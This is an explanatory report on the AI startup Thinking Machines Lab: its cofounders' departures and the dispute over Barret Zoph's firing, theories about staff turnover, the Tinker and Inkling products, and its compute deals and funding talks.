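Tulloch stayed at Meta for about 11 months. He worked in TBD Lab, the group at the center of chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's AI plans, under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. On September 9, 2026, he told colleagues that he was leaving. According to Albergotti's source, he had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, a set of AI models and an assistant that it had announced the day before. Pearl (2026), in *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta*, describes the assistant as an AI agent for ordinary users that can write code and operate a computer. Tulloch gave no public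 reason for leaving and did not tell colleagues where he was going. Meta declined to comment.

He had also left Thinking Machines Lab after a launch. The company released Tinker, its fine-tuning service, at the beginning of October 2025, at most ten days before he told staff he was leaving. Weng left 13 days after the release of Inkling. People who feel responsible for a product often stay until it is released, so their departure date is a poor guide to when they decided to leave. This fits Weng's remark that she had thought about leaving for months.

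### The week Zoph left

Zoph was the company's chief technology officer, but his job had changed well before he left. The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he took a break from work in 2025 and returned in July to a technical role with fewer responsibilities. Zoph told the Journal that managers commonly go back to hands-on work. He said he did that for two months, contributed to several projects, and then took time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family.

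On Monday, January 12, 2026, Zoph and two colleagues met Murati and argued that Zoph should have more power over decisions. According to the Journal's sources, she answered by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave a different but compatible account in a memo to her staff, writing that Zoph told Murati that Monday that he was considering leaving.

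Murati fired him on Wednesday, January 14. She wrote on X that day, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," and named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer. About an hour later, according to The Information, Simo announced on X that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a researcher from the founding team. Both posts were up by 5:32 p.m. in San Francisco, when Bloomberg published the report that Bloomberg Law carries as *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Zoph shared Simo's post and added that he was "super excited".

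Simo wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". An hour is too short to recruit three senior researchers, so there is little reason to doubt her. It also means that Metz and Schoenholz were talking to OpenAI before Zoph was dismissed, so they did not leave in protest at his dismissal. Several of the company's investors told The Information that the news caught them completely off guard.

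### What the two companies said about Zoph

Murati's post gave no reason for the dismissal, but reporters soon learned what she had told her staff. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report by the technology publication Core Memory that she said the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". The Information reported the same phrase, citing a person with knowledge of the situation. *Google hires Thinking Machines co-founder Barret Zoph as a VP of research* (Drecksler, 2026) gives a later and broader version, in which Murati told staff of "a history of performance, conduct and trust issues".

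Simo addressed the allegation in her memo. "We do not share these concerns," she wrote.

Zoph told the Journal that the company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving". He said it had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory".

WIRED's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* gives the longest account of the company's side. In a passage that the news digest Briefly reprinted, a source with direct knowledge says the company's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct in 2025, and that this broke Murati's trust in him. The source also says Murati fired him before she knew he was going to OpenAI.

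WIRED also reported that, around the time the company learned Zoph was returning to OpenAI, it raised concerns internally about whether he had shared confidential information with competitors. Finviz's *Barret Zoph reportedly fired from Thinking Machines by Mira Murati* puts this more strongly, citing a person who told WIRED that Zoph had been accused of doing so. Most companies would worry about their secrets if their chief technology officer were joining a rival, even without evidence of a leak. Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment. None of these accounts offers proof of this allegation or the earlier one, and they rely heavily on anonymous sources.

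The two sides' accounts of the order of events conflict less than the headlines suggest. Zoph could have told Murati on Monday that he might leave, but not where he would go. In that case, Simo would be right that Zoph raised the subject first, and WIRED's source would be right that Murati did not know about OpenAI when she fired him. Zoph's denial is about the reasons the company gave him, so it could be true even if Murati gave her staff different ones. The Monday meeting is the hardest part to reconcile with his denial, because Murati apparently did complain to him about his work. But asking a colleague why he hasn't been doing his job is different from telling him that he is fired for it.

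They disagree about the cause. The timing gives some support to Zoph's account, because the company's leaders dated the alleged misconduct to the previous year and had kept him on since. His talk of leaving and the argument over his powers were new that week. If he had been content to stay in a smaller role, he would probably not have lost his job that Wednesday.

But this doesn't show that Murati invented her reasons. An employer may tolerate a colleague she no longer trusts while she thinks she needs him, and stop once he says he might leave. Zoph's reduced role since July suggests that something had already changed between them, although he describes the change in role as ordinary.

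OpenAI's statement is weak evidence in Zoph's favor. The company had known him for two years as an employee, but it had also spent weeks recruiting him and could hardly have announced the hire while agreeing that he was unethical. Simo did not say whether OpenAI had looked into the allegations, and the company may not have known the details.

Later reports often give only one side of the dispute. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) says that Zoph left in January over "alleged misconduct", which omits his denial and his plan to leave. IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) says he left suddenly after a disagreement with Murati. This is vaguer but safer, because nobody denies the disagreement.

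Weng's exit looks very different from Zoph's, since no report describes an allegation against her or a fight over her role. Both had jobs at OpenAI within a day or so of leaving, but that shows only that OpenAI was hiring from the company throughout the year.

### Metz, Schoenholz and the new chief technology officer

Much less is known about why Metz left, and he does not seem to have given a reason. Murati's post was about Zoph and his successor, so the public learned of Metz's move from Simo. The allegations in the press concern Zoph alone, and it would be unfair to extend them to Metz or Schoenholz just because they moved at the same time.

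Simo said that Zoph would report to her and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. Kahn and Goldman thought it significant that none of them would report to Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. They suggested that the three might want to work on products more than they could at Thinking Machines Lab, which had then released only Tinker. They also repeated a former OpenAI researcher's theory that Simo wanted to damage the lab's fundraising.

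The first suggestion was at least partly right about Zoph, whom OpenAI soon put in charge of selling AI to businesses. It is harder to judge for Metz. OpenAI may have placed him under Zoph simply because it hired the three as a group, and he has since joined a laboratory that builds models.

Chintala, who replaced Zoph, was not one of the six cofounders. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* describes him as a Meta veteran and a cocreator of PyTorch. Murati called him "a brilliant and seasoned leader" and said he had already been a major contributor to the team. Because he already worked there, she could name him in the same post that announced Zoph's exit. If Zoph had fewer responsibilities from July onward, other people must have been doing part of the chief technology officer's job for six months, and the handover may have been smaller than the change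 of title suggests.

The cofounders were harder to replace. Tulloch told staff on October 10 that he was leaving, and Zoph and Metz were gone by January 14, so the company lost half of its six cofounders in just over three months. More researchers followed within days. Chintala and others could take over particular duties, but investors and staff tend to look to founders when a company is in trouble, and only Murati, Schulman and Weng remained.

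The departures probably made Weng's job harder, although she did not blame them in her note. The work on Inkling took place in the same months and would have been demanding even with all six cofounders.

### From OpenAI to Google and Meta

Zoph's second period at OpenAI lasted five months. The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* reported that OpenAI confirmed his departure on June 19, 2026. He had led its sales of AI to businesses, an important job because OpenAI was preparing to go public and had promised to focus on its main sources of revenue. Drecksler says his work included selling Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

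Neither Zoph nor OpenAI gave a public reason. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) rightly warns against using the January allegations to explain the June exit, since nothing public connects them. A simpler explanation is that the job didn't suit him, since he had spent most of his career in research and returned to it in his next job, but this too is a guess.

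On August 26 Zoph said he was joining Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, as a vice president of research. He had worked six years at Google Brain, one of the two groups that Google merged to form it. A Google spokesman said Zoph would bring his experience in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

The reports of these moves disagree on two small points. In *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat (2026) write that Zoph came to Google from a post as vice president of research at OpenAI. That was his title when he first left OpenAI, in September 2024, and The Verge's description of a sales role fits 2026 better. 杨 puts Zoph's departure from OpenAI in August, along with Metz's. OpenAI confirmed Zoph's departure to The Verge in June, so 杨 probably confused the end of one job with the start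 of the next.

Metz stayed at OpenAI for about seven months. Citing a source familiar with the matter, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he started at Meta Superintelligence Labs in the week of August 24. He reports to Wang, who also led the group in which Tulloch worked. Metz and Tulloch were therefore colleagues again for about two weeks, until Tulloch announced he was leaving.

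Schoenholz's current job is less certain. When IT之家 covered Zoph's move to Google in late August, it said all three men had gone to OpenAI and mentioned no later move by Schoenholz. But the article was about Zoph and might well have left one out.

The three cofounders' short stays at their next employers make it less likely that they left Thinking Machines Lab within a year because something was badly wrong there. Tulloch left Meta after about 11 months, Metz left OpenAI after seven and Zoph left it after five. All three had stayed at Thinking Machines for about as long as they stayed at their next employer, or longer. They may have been unlucky twice, but it seems more likely that leading AI researchers now change jobs so readily that a short stay is only modest evidence against an employer, though people who have just left one job may also be more willing than most to leave another.

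Weng seems unlikely to have returned to OpenAI to follow Zoph and Metz. Zoph had been gone for almost six weeks when OpenAI confirmed her hire on July 29, and Metz started at Meta less than a month after that. She had worked at OpenAI for more than six years before 2025 and had plenty of other reasons to go back.

After Weng left, Murati and Schulman were the only cofounders still at the company. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have left. The table gives the last reported position of the other four.

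| Cofounder | Left the company | Stated reason | Went to | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | "Personal reasons", according to the company | Meta | Announced his exit from Meta on September 9, 2026; next job unknown |
| Barret Zoph | January 14, 2026 | Murati reportedly told staff of performance, conduct and trust issues; Zoph says the company fired him only after learning that he would leave | OpenAI, until June 2026 | Vice president of research at Google DeepMind |
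| Luke Metz | January 2026; OpenAI announced his hiring on January 14 | None found | OpenAI, until August 2026 | Researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| Lilian Weng | July 28, 2026 | Stress and workload beyond what her health could sustain | OpenAI | Leader of a team supporting OpenAI's internal research; title undisclosed |

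## Losses from the founding team and the reasons offered

By May 2026, 13 of the 42 people on Thinking Machines Lab's founding team had left, including three of the six cofounders. Business Insider counted them using LinkedIn profiles and its own sources. People often update LinkedIn late, so the true number may have been slightly higher. Seven of the 13 went to Meta, five to OpenAI and one to Elon Musk's xAI, according to The American Bazaar's summary of the report. Weng was still at the company then, and her departure brings the total to 14.

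| Group | Left by May 2026 | With Weng added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole founding team (42) | 13 (31%) | 14 (33%) |
| Cofounders (6) | 3 (50%) | 4 (67%) |
| Other founding members (36) | 10 (28%) | 10 (28%) |

Rafael Rafailov, a researcher, also left the company for Google DeepMind. He isn't one of Business Insider's 13, since none of them went to Google. If he was on the founding team, the total is at least 15, or 36% of the team.

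Later articles often reuse the May figure without adding Weng, as The Next Web did in its July 29 report on her exit. That report dated the count correctly, but readers could easily assume it included her among the three cofounders. By November, the word "founding" had also disappeared. Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a Russian report on the company's fundraising, wrote that a third of the team had left. That would be about 50 people if it meant the whole staff, but a third of the founding team is 14.

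In April, The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) listed five exits to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, and wrongly concluded that the company had lost most of the team that Murati built it around. Nine people were 21% of the team of 42, and exactly half of the cofounders had left by then. The count rose to 13 in May, probably more because of better counting than because of new departures. For example, Kahn and Goldman had reported in January that the researchers Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were also leaving, Guy for OpenAI, but The Next Web counted only Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz as OpenAI hires.

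Losing a third of a founding team may be fairly normal in this field. The Next Web reported in April that OpenAI retains 67% of its researchers and Google DeepMind 78%. With Weng gone, Thinking Machines Lab had kept 67% of its founding team. The comparison is rough, because the article doesn't give the period its retention rates cover, and one might expect founding members to be more committed than the average researcher. The lab had lost four of its six cofounders, which is harder to call normal.

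### Hiring

The company grew as these people left. It had about 30 employees when Murati announced it in February 2025, and a person familiar with the matter told Business Insider in May 2026 that it had more than 150. Only 29 members of the founding team remained by then, so at least four in five employees had joined later. The best-known recruit is Soumith Chintala, the chief technology officer, who came from Meta.

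The company lost more than headcount shows. Joshua Gross, a founding engineer, helped build Tinker from nothing and wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" shaping its early vision. In March 2026 he joined Meta, where he now leads engineering teams. The company can hire engineers to maintain Tinker, but they won't know why Gross and his colleagues built it as they did. Axios makes the general point that research depends on trust and on teams that stay together a long time, so frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle those who remain.

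Those who remained were apparently hard to recruit away. Sam Agre, who cofounded the recruiting firm People In AI, told Business Insider that he had resorted to sending the company's ordinary staff messages with subject lines offering $1.5 million in cash "and up". The company's careers page listed salaries of $350,000 to $475,000. Staff also receive shares, so the real gap is smaller than these figures imply, but many employees seem to have been turning down a large immediate raise.

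### Large pay offers

Business Insider named pay as a major reason for the exits. Some founding members had offers worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. Pay is the best supported of the general explanations, but there is little evidence about particular people. Reporters have put a figure only on Tulloch's offer, $1.5 billion, and he refused that offer. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the January exits had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. The researcher is anonymous and did not say which people.

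Contrary Research reports that Meta approached more than a dozen of the company's researchers in August 2025 and that all of them initially refused, unlike researchers at other labs. By May 2026, seven founding members had gone to Meta. Meta may have raised its offers, but it may not have needed to. Shares in a young company look riskier after its chief technology officer leaves, so an offer refused in August could have been accepted in March even if it was no larger.

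The form of the pay matters as well as the amount. Kahn and Goldman say that Google and Meta have offered researchers large stock packages that vest quickly, sometimes letting them sell shares for cash within months. Suppose an engineer has startup shares worth $40 million on paper, and Meta offers her $20 million in stock that she can soon sell. If she thinks the startup's shares have a 40% chance of keeping their value and will otherwise be worthless, their expected value to her is $16 million, so Meta's offer is better.

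OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, because both have discussed going public, which would let staff sell their shares on the open market. Axios reports that some researchers want to own part of one of these companies before that happens. This could help explain why people returned to OpenAI, but it fits badly with Zoph and Metz leaving within months for Google and Meta, whose shares already trade publicly. Perhaps they preferred stock they could sell immediately. Nobody has published what either man earned at any of these companies.

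Tulloch's exit from Meta also fits poorly with the pay explanation. Money may have drawn him there, but he left after 11 months. If he had been granted the full $1.5 billion package, payable in equal parts over six years, he would have given up about 85% of it. His actual terms are unknown, and he may have been paid much faster. Albergotti could not establish exactly why he left or whether he would continue in AI research.

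Axios adds that some researchers expect their skills to lose value as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, and want to earn as much as they can before then. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly wealthy technology workers, said that even clients with a lot of stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed. No one who left Thinking Machines Lab has publicly given such a reason for leaving.

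There is no public evidence that pay influenced Weng. She did not mention money, and no report gives a figure for an offer from OpenAI. The offer may well have been generous, and someone who leaves a job for her health can still care what the next one pays.

### The one-year cliff

Business Insider also noted that the company had reached its one-year cliff, so early employees could now leave without losing all their shares. This might explain when they left, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to leave.

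Some of the departure dates fit a one-year vesting cliff fairly well. Murati had recruited her cofounders by January 2025, so Zoph and Metz would probably have just passed the cliff when they left in mid-January 2026. Gross and Devendra Chaplot, who went to xAI, left in March, 13 months after the launch. Zoph and his colleagues talked with OpenAI for weeks and may have been waiting for the cliff date, but ordinary hiring takes weeks too.

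Tulloch left in October 2025, probably too early for a cliff of this kind, and Weng left about six months too late for it to explain her timing. The cofounders may not have had a cliff at all. According to Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025), many founders now receive 25% of their shares upfront and 40% within a year. On the ordinary four-year schedule, a founder receives nothing until month 12 and then 25%. Axios did not know which terms Tulloch had, and the other cofounders' terms are not public.

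### Early sales of shares

Founders used to wait for their company to go public or find a buyer before they could get much money out of it. Many now sell some of their shares to investors during an ordinary funding round. The money from these secondary sales goes to the founder, not the company. Axios argued in August 2026 that these sales have weakened founders' reasons to stay.

*Founders are getting huge paydays* (Roberts, 2025) gives examples from cryptocurrency. The payments firm Mesh announced an $82 million round, of which $20 million went to its founder. The chief executive of Farcaster, a social network, took at least $15 million from a $150 million round. Roberts thinks it a "safe bet" that AI founders do the same, but does not report on any AI founders.

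Early share sales are the weakest explanation offered for the departures from Thinking Machines Lab, since no one has reported that a cofounder made one. For now the explanation is general commentary that a founder with $20 million in the bank has, in theory, less to fear from giving up the rest of her shares. Venture investors told Roberts they had seen no evidence that such founders work less hard, and Axios provides none.

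### Computing power and product direction

Training and testing large models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs may struggle to get enough of them because Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, gives priority to the largest buyers. But they also say that the big labs need much of their computing power to serve customers, while a lab with few customers can use most of its chips for research. A researcher could therefore have more chips to work with at a smaller company.

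The destinations seem to fit the computing-power and pay explanations equally well, since Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Google all have huge data centers and can also pay the most. Metz's next move is more informative because he was leaving OpenAI, which was not short of chips by a startup's standards. Fried describes him as the latest leading researcher to jump between several rival labs. Google, which makes its own AI chips and can pay almost anyone, also lost two researchers in July 2026, according to Axios. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, went to Anthropic. People evidently leave companies that have plenty of computing power, even if a shortage gives others an extra reason to go. No one who left Thinking Machines Lab has publicly complained about a shortage.

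Some staff apparently complained that they didn't know what the company would sell. Kahn and Goldman's anonymous source described "frustrations" over product direction but said the company had recently resolved them. Siegler, in *OpenAI Transfers Their Drama IP to Thinking Machines Lab*, cited reports the same week that it still lacked a clear product or business strategy. Confusion doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because people with a clear product to work on also left. Gross had Tinker, and Weng left just after the release of Inkling. Confusion may still have mattered to others in January.

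### Researchers who become founders

Axios's suggestion that AI founders are often researchers at heart is better supported in Weng's case than in anyone else's. She had said she was happiest working on poorly defined problems and did not want to be a cofounder again. But she gave her health as the reason for leaving, so a preference for research helps explain where she went more than why she left.

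Zoph fits the explanation less well, since he asked Murati for more power over decisions and then ran sales at OpenAI before going back to research. Metz's move to OpenAI is consistent with the explanation, but his move to Meta isn't evidence for it, because he was no longer a founder by then. The explanation also doesn't cover the ten founding members who left but were never cofounders.

Axios's other August article says that researchers care about influence over what gets built. Zoph's request for more power supports this, although he and Murati disagree about why he left. Yann LeCun's exit from Meta is a clearer example. The Next Web reports that LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Alexandr Wang. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," he later told the Financial Times. Weng seems to have wanted nearly the opposite,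 since she was trying to reduce her responsibilities.

Axios also argues that AI companies have become so easy to found that their founders haven't suffered enough to feel bound to stay. This describes Weng poorly, since she was ill for months and felt guilty about trying to rest.

### Similar work at every lab

Most leading labs are trying to build general-purpose AI, using similar methods and often the same suppliers. Axios argues that this makes competing and collaborating harder to tell apart. A researcher who improves training methods at one lab can do much the same at another, so she can still use most of what she has learned when she changes employers. Metz's work at three labs within eight months is consistent with this.

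According to The Next Web, Google DeepMind enforces noncompete clauses that keep departing staff from joining a competitor for six to twelve months, while paying them their full salary. California law voids almost all such clauses, which is partly why OpenAI could announce Weng's hiring the day after she left a rival in San Francisco.

But being able to do similar work elsewhere only makes it easier to leave, and doesn't explain why someone would want to. Weng's new job was also not very similar, at least in its stated aims. Thinking Machines Lab wanted to keep people involved in what AI does, while OpenAI hired her partly to help AI improve itself.

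Anthropic is a useful test of several of these explanations. Siegler observed in January that all the AI research labs except Anthropic seemed to be losing cofounders. He used to be a partner at GV, a venture capital firm that later invested in Thinking Machines Lab, but claims no inside knowledge. Anthropic's founders include many researchers, and it builds products much like its rivals', so neither a research background nor product work can be enough to drive founders out. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new staff are coming for the money rather than the mission. That suggests he thinks the mission has helped to keep people, though rising share values must have helped too.

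### Would stricter terms have kept them?

After Tulloch left in October 2025, Axios suggested that investors write stricter terms into their deals with founders, starting with a key-man clause. Investors in a venture capital fund can often stop it from making new investments if certain partners leave, and Axios asked why funds shouldn't demand similar protection from startups. It also suggested slower vesting. By August 2026, Axios had concluded that this "didn't happen" and that founders had instead found it easier to sell shares early.

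Investors competing to get into a deal are in a weak position to demand such terms. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, cites a report by The Information that the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, even though four of its six cofounders had left. Tulloch's case was further complicated because he was hired by Meta, whose board includes Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab's lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz.

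A key-man clause would mainly have protected the investors. It works best when they pay in installments and can withhold the next one, but a company that has just lost a founder may need that money even more. Remaining staff who expected the investors to stop paying would have another reason to leave.

Slower vesting would have made leaving more expensive and might have delayed someone who was undecided. But Meta could have paid Tulloch for the shares he gave up, and Zoph says he was leaving before Murati fired him. Unless the contract made an exception for illness, resigning for health reasons would have cost Weng more, and she might have stayed longer in a job she felt she could no longer physically sustain.

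## The company's models, money and computing power

When Weng left at the end of July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab had a service with paying customers, a newly released model and contracts for billions of dollars of computing power. It had not announced a new valuation in a year. Over the next four months it released three more models and negotiated with investors at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times its valuation after its first funding round.

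### Tinker

Tinker, which the company launched in October 2025, lets customers fine-tune large models without owning the chips. Customers supply the data and decide how to train, and the company runs the training. The company had no model of its own at the time, so it offered other developers' open-weight models. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, these included Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen-235B-A22B.

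Tinker keeps the price down by using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA leaves them alone and trains a small set of extra numbers that correct them. If one layer's weights form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might add two thin grids, one of 4,096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4,096. Together they hold only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original, but multiplying them gives a correction for every number in the full grid. The original weights are the same for every customer, so the company can run many customers' training jobs on the same pool of chips. But two thin grids can't represent every possible correction, so LoRA may do worse than ordinary fine-tuning when a customer wants to change the model a lot.

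Teams at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research completed projects with Tinker before it launched. The company also published the Tinker Cookbook, a free library of examples.

Tinker puts the mission essay's argument into practice. But a company that sells fine-tuning for other developers' models depends on those developers to keep releasing good ones. This dependence was presumably one reason Thinking Machines trained its own model, Inkling.

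### The interaction models

In spring 2026 the company previewed a second line of work, which it calls interaction models. Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI* describes a research model, TML-Interaction-Small, that handles conversation in 200-millisecond slices. This lets it listen while it talks and react to interruptions, whereas most voice assistants wait for the user to finish speaking before they reply. It passes harder tasks to a slower model working in the background.

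The company measured a response time of under 0.4 seconds for its model on a test of turn-taking in conversation, compared with 0.57 seconds for a Google model and 1.18 for an OpenAI model, according to AllMind's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions*. Response times don't measure the quality of the replies. Few outsiders could check the results, because the company ran the tests itself and planned only limited trials for the following months.

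Murati showed the interaction models again in early June. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) called it her first appearance in 18 months. In mid-July the company still described the models as a preview.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling on July 15, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026), the company had made headlines over the previous year mostly for its funding and its partnership with Nvidia. The company's launch post, *Inkling* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active.

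An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every word. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called "experts", and a router that picks a few of them for each word or piece of a word. Inkling uses about 4% of its parameters at a time, so it needs roughly as much computation per word as an ordinary model with 41 billion parameters, but it can store far more knowledge.

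This saves computation but not memory, because the router might pick any expert next, so all of them have to be kept in memory. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, Inkling comes in a full version, which takes two bytes per parameter, and a compressed one. The full version therefore takes up nearly two terabytes, dozens of times the memory of a good laptop. Anyone may download Inkling, but in practice running it requires owning or renting a rack of specialized chips.

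The company trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A token is a word or piece of a word, or the equivalent in other media. The model accepts up to a million tokens of text, images and audio at once. Users can set how long it reasons before answering, which lets them trade quality against cost.

Inkling's results were good for an open-weight model. In Design Arena's test of web development, people vote between two web apps without knowing which models built them, and the votes determine each model's rating. Inkling's rating of 1,257 put it seventh among the 18 models that the company listed, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 5 came first with 1,333. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Sonnet 5's app to Inkling's about 61% of the time. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, was slightly ahead of Inkling with 1,275.

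The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Inkling also scored 30% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and 87% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

The company wrote that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed." It presented Inkling as a good starting point for customization because the model handles several kinds of input, reasons efficiently and is available on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) likewise reported that the company was focusing on customization rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

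This is a reasonable way to sell a model that isn't the best, but also a convenient one. A customer who fine-tunes a stronger model on the same data will usually get a stronger result, so Inkling needs another advantage to make up the difference. It may have one for customers who need audio or want a model and a fine-tuning service from the same supplier. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because they measure models before customization.

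To show what it meant by customization, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself into a version that never uses the letter "e", which is hard to achieve with instructions alone. Inkling planned the job, generated the training data and a test, ran the training on Tinker and loaded the new weights. In a survey of self-improvement published the week before, Weng had predicted that AI would begin by improving its harness, whereas Inkling changed its weights. But the process isn't recursive, because people chose the goal and avoiding one letter doesn't make a model better at fine-tuning.

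The company describes Inkling as trained from scratch, and it did start with its own weights. But Axios reported that the final phase of training used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI, a competing Chinese lab.

The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Inkling* that the model card, the company's description of the model and its tests, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. He found "almost nothing of interest" in the even shorter account of the training data. The lack of detail is disappointing from a company that wants AI to be more widely understood. The company did release the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell versions of the model.

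On July 30, two days after Weng's last day, the company released Inkling-Small. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), the model has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and performs comparably to Inkling at about a quarter of the size. The Decoder's figures support this. Inkling-Small scored 40 on the index, one point below Inkling, and did slightly better on both Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond. It was worse at factual knowledge and at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Since Inkling is more than three times larger but hardly any better, the company has either improved its methods quickly or made poor use of Inkling's extra size.

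### Funding up to July 2026

In July 2025 Murati announced a $2 billion seed round led by Andreessen Horowitz. The other investors included Nvidia, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, AMD and the trading firm Jane Street, according to Malik's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round*.

The $12 billion post-money valuation has better support than the $10 billion that Axios's figures imply. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited people familiar with the deal, who put the valuation at $10 billion before the investment. PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, a summary of later reporting by The Information, also gives $10 billion pre-money. Adding the $2 billion investment gives the $12 billion that Reuters reported. Axios probably took the $10 billion as the value after the round and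 subtracted the new money. If $12 billion is right, the seed investors bought about 17% of the company, rather than the 20% that a $10 billion post-money valuation would imply.

Within months, Murati was seeking much more money. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars* described talks in late 2025 to raise up to $5 billion, at a valuation that one source put at $50 billion or more. The company had launched publicly about nine months earlier and had released only Tinker.

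No round at that price followed, and nobody involved has publicly explained why. Tulloch had already left when the talks became public, so investors could take his exit into account. The company then dismissed its chief technology officer and lost Metz in January 2026, which can't have helped. But $50 billion was a very high price for a company with one new product, and investors might have refused it anyway.

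### The Nvidia and Google agreements

On March 10, 2026, Nvidia announced that Thinking Machines Lab would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin AI systems, with the first due in early 2027. The two companies also agreed to design training and serving systems together. Nvidia made what it called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab but did not disclose the amount.

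AI companies often measure large orders in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a data center can run. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026). The Next Web's *NVIDIA makes ‘significant investment’ in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) put the cost of the computing commitment at tens of billions of dollars. The company had raised $2 billion plus whatever Nvidia invested, so most of that money will have to come later from investors or customers.

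The second agreement supplied chips sooner. Google Cloud (2026) announced on April 22 that Thinking Machines Lab, a customer since 2025, had signed a new contract for more capacity. The lab became one of the first Google Cloud customers to use Nvidia's GB300 systems, and in early tests it trained and ran models twice as fast as on the previous generation of chips. A press release is likely to report the most flattering test, but a large improvement between generations is plausible.

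Google did not give a price for the deal. SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud inks AI infrastructure deal with Thinking Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of "single-digit billions" from TechCrunch's source. Thinking Machines trained Inkling-Small on GB300 systems, probably the ones it rents from Google.

These agreements make it less likely that a shortage of chips caused the departures after April, though the Nvidia systems were still months away when Weng resigned. They also leave the company dependent on its suppliers. Google sells it computing power but also competes with it through Gemini, and hired Zoph in August. Nvidia is both an investor and a supplier, so some of the money it invests is likely to come back as payment for chips.

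### Talks at $40 billion

On September 3, 2026, five weeks after Weng's last day, The Information reported that the company was raising money again. The first version of the story, *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, put the amount at $1 billion or more, with a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The Information later revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but by then other publications had copied the smaller number, and many never corrected it. Dina traced the confusion and added from the updated story that Accel was in talks to lead the round and Nvidia would supply about half of the money.

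Raising $1 billion would cover only a small part of a computing bill in the tens of billions. If the company raised $5 billion to $6 billion, its post-money valuation would be at least $45 billion, and the new investors would own at most about 13% of the company.

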